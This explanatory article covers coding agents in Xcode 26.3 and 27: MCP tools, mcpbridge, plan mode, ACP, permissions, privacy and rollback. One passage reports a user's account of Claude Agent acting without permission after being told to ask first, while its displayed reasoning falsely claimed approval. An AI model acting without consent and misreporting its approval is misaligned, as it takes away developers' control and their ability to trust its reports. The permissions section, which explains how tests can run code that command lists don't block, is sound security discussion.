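Nathan, who manages one of the Xcode intelligence teams, answered that this was to be expected. In chat mode, a model can use about 10 to 15 tools. In agent mode, it can use almost 60 tools in Xcode, as well as command-line tools, if the developer allows it. The program around the model can also manage the model's context and start other agents. Apple's engineers called the number of things an agent can do "basically infinite".

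Having tools is not enough to make something a coding agent, since chat mode has 10 to 15 of them. If all fifteen only looked through the project, the developer would still have to build it. An agent does not need sixty tools either. One with only three, for editing a file, building the project and listing the errors, could have made the repair in the Landmarks demonstration.

The developer needed an agent as well as a local model. *WWDC26*, Gubarenko's (2026) written summary of the session, separates the model from the agent wrapper more clearly than the spoken answers did. Any model the developer selects under Chat, local or cloud, remains an assistant, however capable it is. A local model can use Xcode's tools if it runs inside a local agent that connects through the Agent Client Protocol.

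The model still affects how well the agent works. Nathan warned that a MacBook Air won't run a "super genius" as large as the models companies host on large clusters of chips. A smaller model needs stricter checks, such as tests it must pass before moving on. Otherwise it may keep looping in the wrong direction for quite a while.

Nathan also compared how long each feature works at a time. Predictive code completion saved a developer perhaps two to five seconds. Chat could work for about 30 seconds and return an answer and some code changes. When Apple began adding agents to Xcode, about six months before the session, an agent could sometimes work for half an hour. By June 2026 this had increased to an hour, an hour and a half or sometimes more.

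These figures were an engineer's impressions, and Apple gave no measurements with them. A long run may also be unproductive, since an agent can spend an hour on a bad idea. But the figures show why chat and agents feel so different to use. A developer will probably watch the screen during a 30-second wait but do something else during an hour-long one.

The panel said that agents also handle 30-second tasks all the time and that Apple wants everyone to move from chat to agents. Chat and agents will look much the same on a question that takes one search to answer, but they differ when the first attempt fails.

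### Plan mode

In plan mode, an agent studies the project and proposes a design, but edits no code until the developer approves. The developer has to respond before work can continue, as with an assistant, but the agent still chooses its own steps while preparing the plan and doesn't need separate instructions for each step after approval.

Apple's *Xcode, agents, and you* gives an example from Xcode 27 in which Maxwell and Devin, two members of the Xcode Intelligence team, were building an app to record their gym workouts. To add a tab with insights into past sessions, Maxwell typed `/plan`, followed by the main features, the requirements for different devices and a request for a preview. While the agent was exploring the project, Maxwell asked it for ideas about what to measure. The agent offered several options, and Maxwell chose a summary at the top and a view for each exercise.

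The finished plan was a text document that Maxwell could edit. Maxwell thought it looked thorough and approved it. The agent then changed the code, built the project and corrected the errors that came up. It also had to fix some problems with the app's stored data before it could render the preview. After the approval, it worked much like the agent in the Landmarks demonstration.

A plan can help a developer catch mistakes that a build can't. Apple's engineers said in the question session that the subtlest thing an agent can get wrong is the assumptions behind a request. It may produce something quite different from what the developer wanted, or something that works but is impossible to maintain, and the code can still build. Correcting one sentence in a plan is easier than correcting the 400 lines that follow from it, but the developer has to read the plan carefully enough to find that sentence.

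Xcode can hold back a chat model's changes as proposals. This option would suit an agent badly, because Xcode can't build a change that isn't in the project yet, so the agent would have to stop at its first edit and wait. That is probably why, in plan mode, the developer approves the plan before the agent makes any edits and reviews the code afterward.

An agent can do a lot of independent work while planning. In Apple's *What's new in Xcode 27* (2026), an agent planning a feature for an app about paper airplanes could start sub-agents, each handling part of the job, to explore the project in parallel. It then asked the developer how to approach one part of the problem. During this stage, the agent and its sub-agents searched, read and decided what to look at next, without changing any code.

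### More checks and parallel work in Xcode 27

Autonomy is a matter of degree. An agent that reads ten files to answer a question needs less supervision than a chat model, but it does much less on its own than one that spends an hour building a feature. According to Apple's *What's new in Xcode*, agents in Xcode 27 can take on "the right level of work at each stage". An engineer in the June session said that many people use agents only as a powerful search tool and that there is nothing wrong with that.

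How much work a developer can sensibly hand to an agent depends partly on what the agent can check. Agents in Xcode 26.3 could already build, run tests and capture previews. Apple promised that agents in Xcode 27 could run autonomously for longer because they could check more of their own work. They can try an idea separately in a playground, write and run tests, inspect a preview and operate the app in the simulator.

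In the Landmarks demonstration, Ken had to open the app to find out whether the weather appeared. An agent that can use the simulator could open a landmark, tap the weather and look for the forecast itself. It might then discover a missing entitlement that a successful build would not reveal.

Previews help with faults that are easy to see but hard to express in a test. In the workout app, Devin asked the agent to suggest chart types and generate a preview of each with artificial data. After choosing one, Devin drew a sketch on an iPad and asked the agent to match it. While working, the agent rendered a preview to compare its chart with the sketch. Devin still wanted a fade-in animation and a different line color, which the sketch did not include, and marked where they belonged in the code.

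Maxwell also asked the agent to write tests for the changes to the app's data. It wrote twelve, all of which passed, and Maxwell said they could "know with confidence that the insights view is reliable". Passing tests don't justify that much confidence, because an agent that gets the calculation of a person's progress wrong can write the same mistake into both the code and the test. The tests are good evidence that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the task, but a developer still has to check that the interpretation is right.

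OpenAI went further in the command-line version of Codex with a `/goal` command, added in April 2026, which Willison describes in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. When the model ends a turn, Codex automatically adds instructions to continue, until the model judges that it has reached the goal or the token budget runs out. In an ordinary conversation, a developer who found the work incomplete would have to type those instructions. The budget limits the work regardless of the model's judgment.

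In Xcode 27, developers can also run several conversations at once. Devin asked one agent to translate the workout app into Filipino. It divided the job among sub-agents, which found the text in different parts of the app and translated it. Willison left the user out of the definition to cover cases like this, where the main agent gives the sub-agents their goals. While they worked, Devin opened a second conversation and asked for labels that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, could read aloud.

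Parallel conversations let one developer hand over more work at a time, though they don't make each agent more capable. They can also help the developer keep up with that work. One of Apple's engineers uses a second conversation to ask about the code the first agent is writing, or about an unfamiliar part of Apple's SDKs that the code uses. Xcode's sidebar lists the conversations and shows which ones need an answer. The developer no longer has to start every build, but now has to answer several agents' questions and review several sets of changes.

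## The Xcode tools that agents can use

Xcode 26.3 gives agents about 20 tools, which let them read and change files, build the app, run its tests, capture previews and search Apple's documentation. Xcode offers the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for making a program's tools available to agents. An agent that supports MCP can therefore use them from a terminal or another editor as well as from Xcode's sidebar.

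Agents could build Apple apps before Xcode offered these tools. They used `xcodebuild`, Apple's command-line program for building and testing, and independent developers had wrapped it in their own MCP tools. One of these projects, XcodeBuildMCP, later planned to add Apple's tools. Its *Xcode IDE MCP Bridge Plan (Xcode 26.x xcrun mcpbridge)* lists what it would gain that `xcodebuild` cannot do: turn a preview into an image, search the documentation, run a few lines of code in the context of a file, and list the problems in Xcode's sidebar. For plain builds and tests, Apple's tools are mostly a more convenient version of what agents already had.

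### How a request reaches Xcode

An agent sends MCP messages as text, but other programs reach Xcode's functions through XPC, Apple's system for communication between processes. Apple therefore includes with Xcode a small program called `mcpbridge`, which translates between the two, as Cursor's documentation explains. The agent starts it with the command `xcrun mcpbridge`, where `xcrun` is an Apple command that finds a program in the copy of Xcode the developer has selected.

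Suppose an agent has changed some code and now has to build the project:

1. When the agent connects, it asks `mcpbridge` for the list of tools. The reply contains each tool's name, a description in English and the format of its input and output. The agent gives this list to the model.
2. The model requests `XcodeListWindows`, which describes the open Xcode windows. From the result, it gets the identifier of the tab that holds the project.
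3. The model requests `BuildProject` with that identifier. The agent writes the request as an MCP message and sends it to `mcpbridge`.
4. `mcpbridge` passes the request to Xcode through XPC. Xcode builds the project, and the agent waits until the build is over.
5. Xcode's result returns through `mcpbridge` to the agent, which adds it to the model's context.

The second step is needed because a developer may have several projects open. Of the 20 tools, 18 require a tab identifier. The exceptions are `XcodeListWindows` and the documentation search, which doesn't depend on a project.

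### The 20 tools in Xcode 26.3

*Xcode 26.3.0 RC 1 MCP tools/list response* (keith, 2026) gives the complete list of tools that the first release candidate sends to an agent. The list, posted the day after Apple announced Xcode 26.3, contains 20 tools, the same number that Cursor's documentation gives.

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Files | `XcodeLS`, `XcodeGlob`, `XcodeGrep`, `XcodeRead`, `XcodeWrite`, `XcodeUpdate`, `XcodeMV`, `XcodeMakeDir`, `XcodeRM` |
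| Builds and errors | `BuildProject`, `GetBuildLog`, `XcodeListNavigatorIssues`, `XcodeRefreshCodeIssuesInFile` |
| Tests | `GetTestList`, `RunAllTests`, `RunSomeTests` |
| Previews | `RenderPreview` |
| Code snippets | `ExecuteSnippet` |
| Documentation | `DocumentationSearch` |
| Open windows | `XcodeListWindows` |

The file tools follow the structure of the Xcode project, which can differ from the folders on disk. `XcodeRead` returns up to 600 lines by default, with line numbers. `XcodeWrite` creates or overwrites a file and adds any new file to the project, a step an agent working directly on disk could miss. `XcodeRM` removes a file from the project and, unless the agent asks otherwise, moves the file itself to the Trash, so the developer can get it back.

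To change part of a file, the model gives `XcodeUpdate` the old text and its replacement. The Xcode 26 assistant in the 2025 beta had to write out the whole file. If the model misquotes the old text, the edit fails. The result includes the number of replacements, so the agent can see that it failed, read the file again and retry.

Xcode gives agents four tools for errors because a full build can be slow and isn't always necessary. `XcodeRefreshCodeIssuesInFile` returns the problems the compiler currently finds in a single file. `XcodeListNavigatorIssues` returns the problems the developer can see in Xcode's sidebar, including some that aren't in the code, such as a failure to find the right version of a package (reusable code, often from another developer). Xcode can mark each problem as fresh or stale. A stale problem comes from an earlier build and may no longer exist, because something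 has changed since. Without this mark, an agent could waste time on an error it had already fixed.

An agent can list the available tests and run only those relevant to its change. Xcode returns the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests, followed by up to 100 individual results with the failures first. In the release candidate, each result had fields for the test's name, identifier, target and state, but none for the reason it failed. An agent would have to find the reason another way, such as by reading the test and running part of the code separately.

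`ExecuteSnippet` runs a few lines of code as if they were part of a chosen file and returns whatever they print. In Apple's 2025 demonstration, a missing minus sign put the Grand Canyon in China, and an agent could have used this tool to find the error.

`RenderPreview` builds a preview and returns the location of an image file. The agent then has to open the file, and its model must be able to interpret images. `DocumentationSearch` looks for pages close in meaning to the query, so the model doesn't need to know the exact name of a function. It found the material on Liquid Glass in the Landmarks demonstration.

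### A build error in two forms

Consider an agent that adds a row to the film app described earlier. It writes `movie.name`, although the property in `Movie` is `title`. On the command line, the compiler would print something like this:

```
/Users/anna/Films/MovieRow.swift:24:20: error:
value of type 'Movie' has no member 'name'
        Text(movie.name)
             ~~~~~ ^~~~
```

`BuildProject` would return the error in labeled fields. The reply below is made up, but its field names come from keith's list:

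```
{
  "buildResult": "Build failed",
  "errors": [
    {
      "classification": "error",
      "filePath": "/Users/anna/Films/MovieRow.swift",
      "lineNumber": 24,
      "message": "Value of type 'Movie' has no member 'name'"
    }
  ]
}
```

A current model can easily read either the structured output or the compiler's text. The compiler's text also gives the position within the line and shows the faulty code. Vaughan (2026), in *Xcode 27 and Codex CLI*, still considers the structure the critical advantage over `xcodebuild`, because a model that receives free text has to work out which part is the file, the line or the severity.

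This advantage is small for a single error and larger for a whole build. Besides the errors, the full log contains the complete command for every step and everything those steps print. An agent that reads all of it fills the model's context with text it doesn't need. If it searches the log for "error" instead, it also finds every command that mentions a file called `ErrorView.swift`. With `BuildProject`, it gets only a list of errors.

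After the error above, the agent could use `XcodeGrep` to find the definition of `Movie`, correct the name with `XcodeUpdate` and build again. The file and line fields are optional because some errors, such as a missing signing certificate, have no location in the code. When the short version isn't enough, the agent can use `GetBuildLog` to filter the log by severity, file or wording. It returns at most 100 issues, along with the location of the full text.

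### What Xcode 27 added

None of the 20 tools simply launched the app or let an agent tap through it.

Apple filled this gap in Xcode 27. The first beta raised the number of tools available through `mcpbridge` from 21 to 48, according to *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge* (Lemeden, 2026). `RunProject` builds and launches the app, and `GetConsoleOutput` returns the messages the app writes while running. `InvokeDebuggerCommand` sends commands to the same debugging session that the developer sees in Xcode. An agent can use it to pause the app at a chosen line and inspect the values there.

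Other new tools let the agent operate a simulator or a real device. After a tap, a swipe or typing, the agent gets a screenshot and a structured description of the elements on the screen. Apple requires it to take the coordinates for the next tap from the description, not the screenshot, presumably because models are poor at judging exact positions in an image. Lemeden, who had relied on separate command-line tools to run and operate apps, thought this addition alone would remove a whole class of workarounds.

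The new tools also cover project settings. The release candidate of Xcode 26.3 had no tool for entitlements, so the agent in the Landmarks demonstration probably edited the relevant file as text. Xcode 27 has `AddEntitlement` for protected services and `AddInfoPlist` for settings such as the sentence that explains why an app uses the camera. Apple also mentions tools for changing build settings and choosing the device the app runs on in the beta's release notes, quoted in *Xcode 27 Announced* (Tsai, 2026).

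An agent can find and investigate crashes that happened on customers' devices. `GetTopCrashIssues` lists the crashes in an app that affected the most devices over the previous 14 days, and another tool gets the logs for one of them, with Apple's recommendations. In Xcode 26.3, a developer would have had to find the crash report and give it to the agent.

### Apple's instructions and bundled documents

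Because a model with all these tools can still write outdated Swift, Xcode also gives agents instructions and reference material from Apple. Apple stores these in files inside the Xcode app, where anyone can read them. The developer Artem Novichkov copied the files from Xcode 26.3 into a public collection called *xcode 26 system prompts*.

One file, `AgentSystemPromptAddition`, supplements the instructions that Anthropic or OpenAI wrote for their own agents. It covers the MCP tools, the documentation search and Apple's preferred coding style. A separate file describes the project's structure and files. Like the instructions in the 2025 beta, the prompts in the collection favor Apple's own technology. They also discourage recommending other developers' packages unless the project already uses them.

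*Xcode 26.3* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Novichkov about an instruction for agents to avoid Combine, an older Apple framework for handling values that arrive over time, and use Swift's newer `async` and `await` features instead. Novichkov declared Combine "officially dead", but noted that Apple had not formally deprecated it. Developers who read the file thus learned of a preference that Apple had not made official.

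Agents don't always follow the instructions about tools. Gui Rambo, another developer in Tsai's collection, spent several hours with agents in Xcode 26.3 and found that they sometimes tried to use terminal commands instead of Xcode's tools, even to read a file. Rambo found this by far the most frustrating part of the integration, though telling an agent to use Xcode usually worked. The agents may try terminal commands because they also work in terminals, where such commands are normal.

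The collection also contains 20 documents on new features of Apple's systems. Four explain how to use Liquid Glass in different kinds of interface. Others cover 3D charts, alarms, styled text and Apple's on-device language model.

One of the documents, for example, is a guide to `InlineArray`, a Swift type for a list whose length never changes. The guide recommends it for code that must run fast and for lists that the app changes in place but rarely copies, and advises against it for lists that need to grow. Christian Tietze, who writes about Mac development, found this useful and quoted it in *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans*. Tsai also records that Tietze thought such a summary was "painfully absent" from Apple's normal documentation of the type.

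Tietze suspected that a language model had written the documents, because their tone was inconsistent, and hoped that someone at Apple had checked them. Checking would matter more for these documents than for an ordinary help page, because many agents could copy the same mistake into many apps, whereas a developer may notice that an example doesn't work and look elsewhere. Builds would catch some of these mistakes, but not bad advice about when to use a feature.

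For Xcode 27, Apple also packaged guidance as skills. A skill is a folder with a main text file that explains how to do a kind of task, often alongside reference documents or scripts. Xcode chooses skills that suit the developer's request, and the developer can also start one with a slash command, such as `/plan`. According to Khoa Pham, whom Tsai quotes, Apple's skills cover subjects such as updating older apps and checking security settings, and developers can export them all with one command, which lets agents outside Xcode use them too.

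Developers can add their own guidance in a project's `AGENTS.md` file, which agents in Xcode 27 read if they support that format. Apple's *Extending and customizing agents* lists separate configuration folders for Claude Agent, Codex and Gemini, for settings that should apply only in Xcode. Developers can use these folders to choose a default model or connect more tools.

### Three ways to connect an agent

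A developer can install an agent in Xcode, connect an outside agent through MCP, or have Xcode host an agent through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). MCP lets an agent use Xcode's tools, while ACP puts the conversation with the agent in Xcode's sidebar.

| | Installed in Xcode | Connected through MCP | Hosted through ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer types | Xcode | The agent's own app or a terminal | Xcode |
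| Who installs the agent | Xcode | The developer | The developer |
| Examples | Claude Agent, Codex, Gemini | Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor | OpenCode, Devin |
| Available since | Xcode 26.3 (Gemini since 26.6) | Xcode 26.3 | Xcode 26.6 |

The easiest option is to install an agent through Xcode's settings. The developer opens the Intelligence section, clicks Get next to the agent, clicks Install and signs in. The agent automatically gets access to building, testing and Xcode's other functions, and Xcode keeps the agent up to date where possible.

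Some developers could not find the Get button after updating. In the Apple forum thread *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents (Codex / Claude Agent)*, a developer reported that both agents had disappeared from the Intelligence settings, although the chat models still worked. The solution was to download the agents from Components, a different part of the settings. Another reply warned that Apple Intelligence has to be on before Xcode starts, and that it isn't available in some regions.

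To connect an outside agent, the developer first turns on "Allow external agents to use Xcode tools" in the same Intelligence settings. The agent then needs to know how to start the bridge. For Codex, this takes one command in the terminal, according to Vaughan:

```
codex mcp add xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge
```

The part after the two dashes is the command that Codex runs whenever it needs Xcode. The developer can check the connection with `codex mcp list`. The developer must open the project in Xcode before giving Codex a task. Claude Code has a similar command and can save the connection in `.mcp.json` in the project's folder. Colleagues who download the project then get the same setup, but each of them still has to approve it.

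This route suits developers who already work with an agent outside Xcode and want to keep the conversation there. But it didn't help those who wanted to use a different agent in Xcode's interface. In *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, the developer with private models had been using OpenCode, an agent that works with many providers, and couldn't find an option to select it in Xcode.

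ACP solved that problem. On 25 June 2026, Apple released Xcode 26.6 with support for ACP and with Gemini as the third agent that Xcode can install (Hall, 2026, *Apple adds Google Gemini coding assistant in Xcode 26.6 update*). People testing Xcode 27 had already been able to use Gemini for about two weeks. Before Xcode 26.6, developers could connect Gemini to the assistant only as a chat model, by setting up Google's service themselves.

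To add an ACP agent, the developer clicks "Add an Agent" in the Intelligence settings and enters the agent's details, including where its program is on the Mac. Lemeden uses OpenCode as an example and finds the location with the command `which opencode`. To add the coding agent Devin, the developer must first install its command-line program and sign in there, according to Devin's documentation.

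An ACP agent still needs MCP to build the app or capture a preview. It uses ACP for the conversation with the developer and MCP for Xcode's tools.

Apple's engineers were asked in June 2026 what advantage Xcode's built-in features have over outside agents. According to Gubarenko's summary, they listed knowledge of the project, of Apple's SDKs and of good practice on its platforms, as well as direct access to the tools. Outside agents now have much of this, since they can search the documentation through MCP and use the exported skills. The built-in agents' main remaining advantage is that all of it works without setup.

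### Plug-ins

Apple introduced plug-ins with Xcode 27 in June 2026. They bring outside tools into Xcode, whereas `mcpbridge` lets outside agents use Xcode's tools. A plug-in can contain skills, sub-agents and connections to other companies' MCP tools. The developer adds one in the Intelligence settings, for example by entering its web address, and chooses which parts to install.

Apple named GitHub, where many developers store their code, and Figma, which makes design software, as the first companies whose tools developers could install through plug-ins. With Figma's tools, for example, an agent might look up the spacing in a designer's layout while writing the code for that screen. Developers could already connect such tools before plug-ins, but they had to write the settings in an agent's configuration files themselves.

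### Limits and workarounds

The agent features need a newer version of macOS than Xcode 26.3 itself does. In *Does Xcode 26.3's official MCP Server require Apple Silicon?*, a developer with an Intel Mac on macOS 15.7.4 reported that `mcpbridge` crashed at launch, with an error showing that it couldn't find a function it expected in macOS. The same command worked on a newer Mac with an Apple processor, so the developer suspected that the Intel processor was the cause. An Apple product manager replied that the features require macOS 26.2 or later.

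That answer explains the crash, but not whether upgrading macOS would have been enough on an Intel Mac. The later forum thread about missing agents lists an Apple processor among the requirements for the built-in agents. Xcode 27 doesn't run on Intel Macs, so the question no longer applies. Its final version needs macOS 26.6 or later, according to the release notes that Tsai quotes.

A different fault affected Macs that met the requirements. If an MCP tool declares the format of its results, it must return them in a field called `structuredContent`. Xcode's tools declared their formats, but some replies lacked the field. A program that strictly enforces the standard could therefore reject the result of a successful build. Glama's *Xcode MCP Bridge Wrapper* describes a small program that runs between the agent and `mcpbridge` and repairs these replies. Documentation for the Cursor editor now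 describes a direct connection to `mcpbridge`, so Cursor, at least, no longer seems to need the repair.

Agents also have trouble with packages. In the forum thread *Xcode MCP*, a developer wanted an agent in Xcode 27 to add a package from GitHub, require version 1.2.0 or later and link it to the app. The agent could tell from a failed build that the package was missing, but the developer found no tool for adding packages, removing them or changing their versions. The developer asked Apple for such tools.

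Until Apple provides tools for adding packages, the simplest solution is for the developer to add the package in Xcode and let the agent continue. An agent could edit the project file as text, but one mistake can stop Xcode from opening the project. For build settings, Apple's tool descriptions require agents to use the new tools instead of editing the project file.

### Using the tools without Xcode's window

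In Xcode 26.3, agents could use the tools only while Xcode was running with the project open, which was inconvenient for developers who worked mainly in a terminal.

The fifth beta of Xcode 27 added a server that offers the same tools without opening Xcode's window. In *Headless Xcode*, Novichkov (2026) used it with Claude Code to create a small reading-list app, build it, check its previews and try it in the simulator. An administrator must first enable the server with `sudo xcrun mcp-server enable`, and `xcrun mcp-server start` then launches it. The agent still connects through `mcpbridge`. An icon in the Mac's menu bar shows when the server is working and opens a list of the connected agents and open projects.

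The developer has to approve both the agent and the project's folder before the agent can act. Novichkov also gave Claude Code ten of Apple's skills for guidance. Exporting them briefly opened Xcode, the only time its window appeared. A setting in `.mcp.json` made the agent use the beta, so Novichkov could keep the release version of Xcode for daily work. In August 2026, Novichkov warned that the server's commands might still change after the beta.

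## What an agent may do and what code leaves the Mac

An agent working in Xcode can change files, run programs and send code to the company that provides its model. Xcode asks the developer for permission before some of these actions, and the developer can reverse some of them afterward. But an agent can run its own tests without anyone approving the code in them, and the developer can't retrieve a file once it has gone to a provider.

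### Running code on the Mac

Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, a statement dated 3 February 2026, lists what agents can do through MCP: search code, get build logs, build the project and, last on the list, "arbitrary code execution". A developer who wanted to try Claude Agent was worried by that phrase and asked in the Apple forum thread *Agentic Coding and Privacy* whether it meant a backdoor to the Mac.

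An Apple engineer wrote that agents run code in two ways. They can use command-line tools, which people normally run from a terminal, and Xcode has a permission system for these. They can also run the project itself. Agents run tests to check the code they write, so the Mac executes code that the developer did not write and may not have read, and the engineer wrote that "there's no getting around it."

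Blocking every terminal command therefore doesn't stop an agent from running code. An agent without permission to use the command that deletes a folder could still, in principle, write a Mac app test that deletes the folder, as long as the app has access to it. The engineer advised developers not to give an app more entitlements than it needs while an agent is working on it. Xcode also won't start an agent when Xcode itself is running in a "highly elevated state", which gives it far more power over the Mac than a program normally has.

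### How the permissions changed before release

The privacy statement for the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3 already described some controls. Xcode sent nothing to a provider until the developer turned that provider on, and the developer chose separately whether to install the agent. After that, an agent launched in Xcode automatically got access to the project and to Xcode's functions. If an agent was launched from another program, such as a terminal, Xcode asked for permission each time.

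On the day of the announcement, Rui Carmo, who writes the blog Tao of Mac, commented that Claude and Codex had arrived in Xcode "without the usual guardrails". His is the only remark in Tsai's collection of early reactions that mentions guardrails. Carmo did not specify which ones were missing and was unsure how deeply Apple had connected the agents to Xcode. After watching Codex work for half an hour and modify every file in a project, Troughton-Smith thought it would be fun for new projects but refused to use it on his existing apps.

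The second release candidate followed on 20 February. Apple did not point out what was new, but Tsai compared the release notes with the earlier version and found an added sentence about a "comprehensive permissions system". Apple said the system gave developers "fine-grained control" over what "external agentic coding tools" could do.

The new sentence is good evidence that Apple worked on permissions between the two candidates, but the first candidate may already have had some controls that Apple left out of the notes. "External" could refer only to agents running outside Xcode, or to any agent made by another company. In the current version, at least, the permission settings are in the section for agents in Xcode, so they cover the installed ones.

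According to Apple's setup instructions, an installed agent gets Xcode's building and testing functions automatically. The permission system mainly limits what the agent can do beyond that. AppleInsider therefore overstated the limits on installed agents when it reported on the final release that agents "must request explicit access to project resources".

### Allowed commands and tools

Apple's documentation describes two lists on the Permissions page of Xcode's Intelligence settings. Allowed Commands contains programs that an agent may run as if from a terminal, and the developer can add one by typing its name. Allowed Tools contains other operations, and the developer can remove any of them. Permissions that the developer grants during a conversation also appear on this page.

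Xcode allows some commands by default. The engineer in the forum thread described them as relatively safe and said developers could freely add or remove them. A tester of Xcode 27 later recalled that the list probably included `ls`, `head`, `tail`, `grep` and `pwd`. These commands show the contents of a folder, the beginning or end of a file, lines that contain a given text, and the current folder. None of them changes a file, but some can show an agent text the developer would rather keep private.

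If an agent wants to use a command that isn't on the list, Xcode asks the developer, who can approve the request or always allow the command. Xcode also asks about some of its own tools. In the June 2026 question session, Apple's engineers said these included tools that can move or delete files, even inside the project.

A command's name only partly indicates what it will do. `git`, for example, can list a project's earlier versions, but it can also discard all the work since the last one. A developer who approves a single request can read the whole command first, while one who always allows `git` has permitted both uses in advance.

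In the Apple forum thread *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, the tester who remembered the five commands described becoming nervous when Gemini downloaded web pages to the Mac. The tester removed Gemini's web tools, then deleted all its other permissions too, expecting at worst extra prompts. After that, the agent could no longer read the files of one project, though it still worked in another.

Putting `ls` back did not help, so the empty list may not have caused the problem. The tester could not restore the original settings to check, because Xcode had no reset button and reinstalling it left the list empty. It would help to write down the defaults before experimenting with them.

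A developer can also tell an agent in the chat to ask before acting, but this is much weaker than a permission setting because it works only if the model follows the instruction. With a permission prompt, Xcode can withhold the operation until the developer answers. A user in the forum thread *Xcode 26.4* reported that Claude Agent went ahead despite being told to ask first, and wrote in its displayed reasoning that it had approval, which the user had never given.

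### Frequent prompts and standing permission

Approval prompts are safest when they are rare enough for the developer to read. If an agent needs approval 40 times in an hour, the developer has to answer every 90 seconds on average, which makes other work hard. After the first dozen harmless requests, the developer is tempted to click Allow without reading, and the prompts then provide little protection.

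If the developer chooses "allow always", the agent can work without interruptions while the developer is away, but the developer may learn about a bad command only after the agent has run it. The engineer in *Agentic Coding and Privacy* argued against blocking everything, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from combining command-line tools in ways the developer had not thought of. For a first try, the engineer suggested a new project in a clean environment, where a mistake would do little harm.

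Apple also tries to have Xcode show fewer approval prompts. The Xcode 27 tester found an instruction for Gemini to avoid commands such as `ls` and `find` when looking up basic information about the project, because the user might have to approve "every single one". Xcode's own file tools can provide the same information.

Developers who connect agents from outside Xcode have had more trouble. *Reducing the friction of using Xcode’s MCP bridge from external coding agents*, by the developer of a small program called xcodecli, reports that authorization prompts kept interrupting the work, especially after reconnecting or switching between agents. The program keeps a connection open longer, so the developer has to start a new one less often, but it does not bypass the prompts.

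Some repeated prompts are bugs. Users of the Cursor editor clicked Allow when macOS prompted them to let Cursor access Xcode, but later got the same prompt again. In the Cursor forum thread *Repeated macOS TCC prompt “Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode”*, Cursor's staff confirmed that part of the editor lacked an entitlement, which prevented macOS from saving their answer. The forum closed the thread automatically before the problem was solved. In a second thread with the same title, another user reported getting the prompt at every request, while Claude Code had needed only one approval.

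Some people hit a worse bug in Xcode 27. A developer using Claude in the first finished version wrote in Apple's *Coding intelligence* forum that Xcode crashed whenever it needed permission for a terminal command, and that each restart used a lot of tokens. A bug like this pushes people to grant standing permission for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Restricting files instead of commands

Xcode 27 also has a managed security mode, which Apple's engineers described in June 2026 as an early preview. In this mode, Xcode controls an agent's actions at the level of the file system, the part of macOS that stores and opens files. The agent can work without the developer approving each command, but the mode limits which files its actions can reach.

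Limiting which files an agent can reach protects against the danger better than a list of commands does. `grep` is harmless when an agent searches the project for a function name, but not when it searches a folder of private letters. A limit on files should also help with long runs, since the agent can try many commands inside the permitted area without stopping to ask.

Even in this mode, an agent that may work on a project can usually read anything valuable in it, such as the secret key in the film app described earlier. Restricting file access also doesn't show whether the code is good. And because Apple called the mode an early preview, developers should probably not rely on it as their only protection.

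### An agent that needs a file outside the project

In the June session, a developer asked whether an agent could look at code in another project on the same Mac. Suppose Anna is working on the film app in `/Users/anna/Films` and wants it to store downloaded posters. She asks the agent to reuse code she wrote for a recipe app, in `/Users/anna/Recipes/ImageCache.swift`.

Anna's first option is to put both projects in one Xcode workspace, which lets her open several projects together. According to Gubarenko's summary, Apple recommends this when the projects belong to the same task. The agent can then see both projects without further setup, but this gives it access to the whole recipe app when Anna wanted to share only one file.

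Her second option is to leave the recipe app where it is and give the agent the path to the file. With the default settings, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent tries to read `ImageCache.swift`. The file is outside the workspace, so Xcode asks Anna for permission.
2. Anna checks the path and approves. If she expects to need the recipe app often, she can grant lasting access.
3. The agent reads the file and adds its text to the model's context. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the code leaves the Mac at this point.
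4. The agent writes a version for the film app, builds the project and fixes any errors.

Anna should be more careful if the agent next asks to change the original file, perhaps to make both apps use the same code. Changing a file carries different risks from reading it, and Apple's engineers singled out copying, moving and deleting files in other folders as actions the developer should control. The film app's version history doesn't include the recipe app, so if the agent damages `ImageCache.swift`, Anna will need the recipe app's own history or a backup to restore it.

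### Undoing an agent's changes

Troughton-Smith's worry about existing apps is mostly a problem of undoing bad edits. An agent has to edit the project to be useful, so a permission system can't block every bad edit without blocking useful ones too. The developer needs a quick way to return to the earlier code.

Another developer in the June session asked Apple for a button to undo all of an agent's changes after it had edited ten files. Nathan, one of the engineers, replied that the slider in the conversation history already did this, one turn at a time.

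If an agent worked for an hour on one request, moving the slider back one turn removes all of that hour's changes, including the good ones. The engineers suggested asking the agent to undo one part and keep another, since it has a record of what it did. This is more flexible, but the model has to work out the reversal and edit the files again. The Xcode 27 tester called rolling back changes this way "painful, slow, and expensive". The slider is better when the developer wants to discard everything.

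Git covers the longest period, since a developer can restore a committed version weeks later, after the conversation with the agent has ended. Xcode's history also depends on Git, so a project without a repository has neither. When a developer creates a project, Xcode ticks the box for a repository by default.

Apple's engineers urged people who work alone to use Git too, because many think it is for teams. They also recommended writing informative commit messages, which agents can read as well. Nathan had traced a bug in one of his apps to a wrong assumption made during unrelated work. He could do this only because Git had kept the explanation with the change.

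The simplest precaution is to commit everything before giving an agent a large task. The developer can then compare the result with a version that worked, keep the files that improved and restore the rest.

None of this can reverse what happened outside the project's files. If a test deletes records from an online database, restoring the test's code won't bring the records back.

### What goes to the provider, and on what terms

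An agent has to send code to its model to work on it, so the text of any file it reads goes to the model's provider with the request, unless the model runs on the developer's own hardware. Apple's privacy statement lists project files, source code and build settings among the information that models or agents may access. Apple's engineers said in June that requests go directly to the provider and that Apple doesn't see their contents.

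Apple collects a little information about the traffic, such as the number of requests and the approximate size of requests and answers. If a developer reports a problem from a conversation, Apple also receives any content the developer includes. In its summary of a 2025 question session, Apple promised never to use any part of a developer's code to train its own models.

What the provider may do with the code depends on how the developer connects:

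| Connection | Whose terms apply | Storage and training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in chat, without an account | Limits set out by Apple | OpenAI must not train on the code, or store it unless the law requires |
| ChatGPT in chat, with an account | OpenAI's, with the account's settings | OpenAI may store the code and train on it |
| Another company's chat model | The provider's | Depends on the provider and account |
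| Codex, Claude Agent or another agent | The agent's | Depends on the provider and account |
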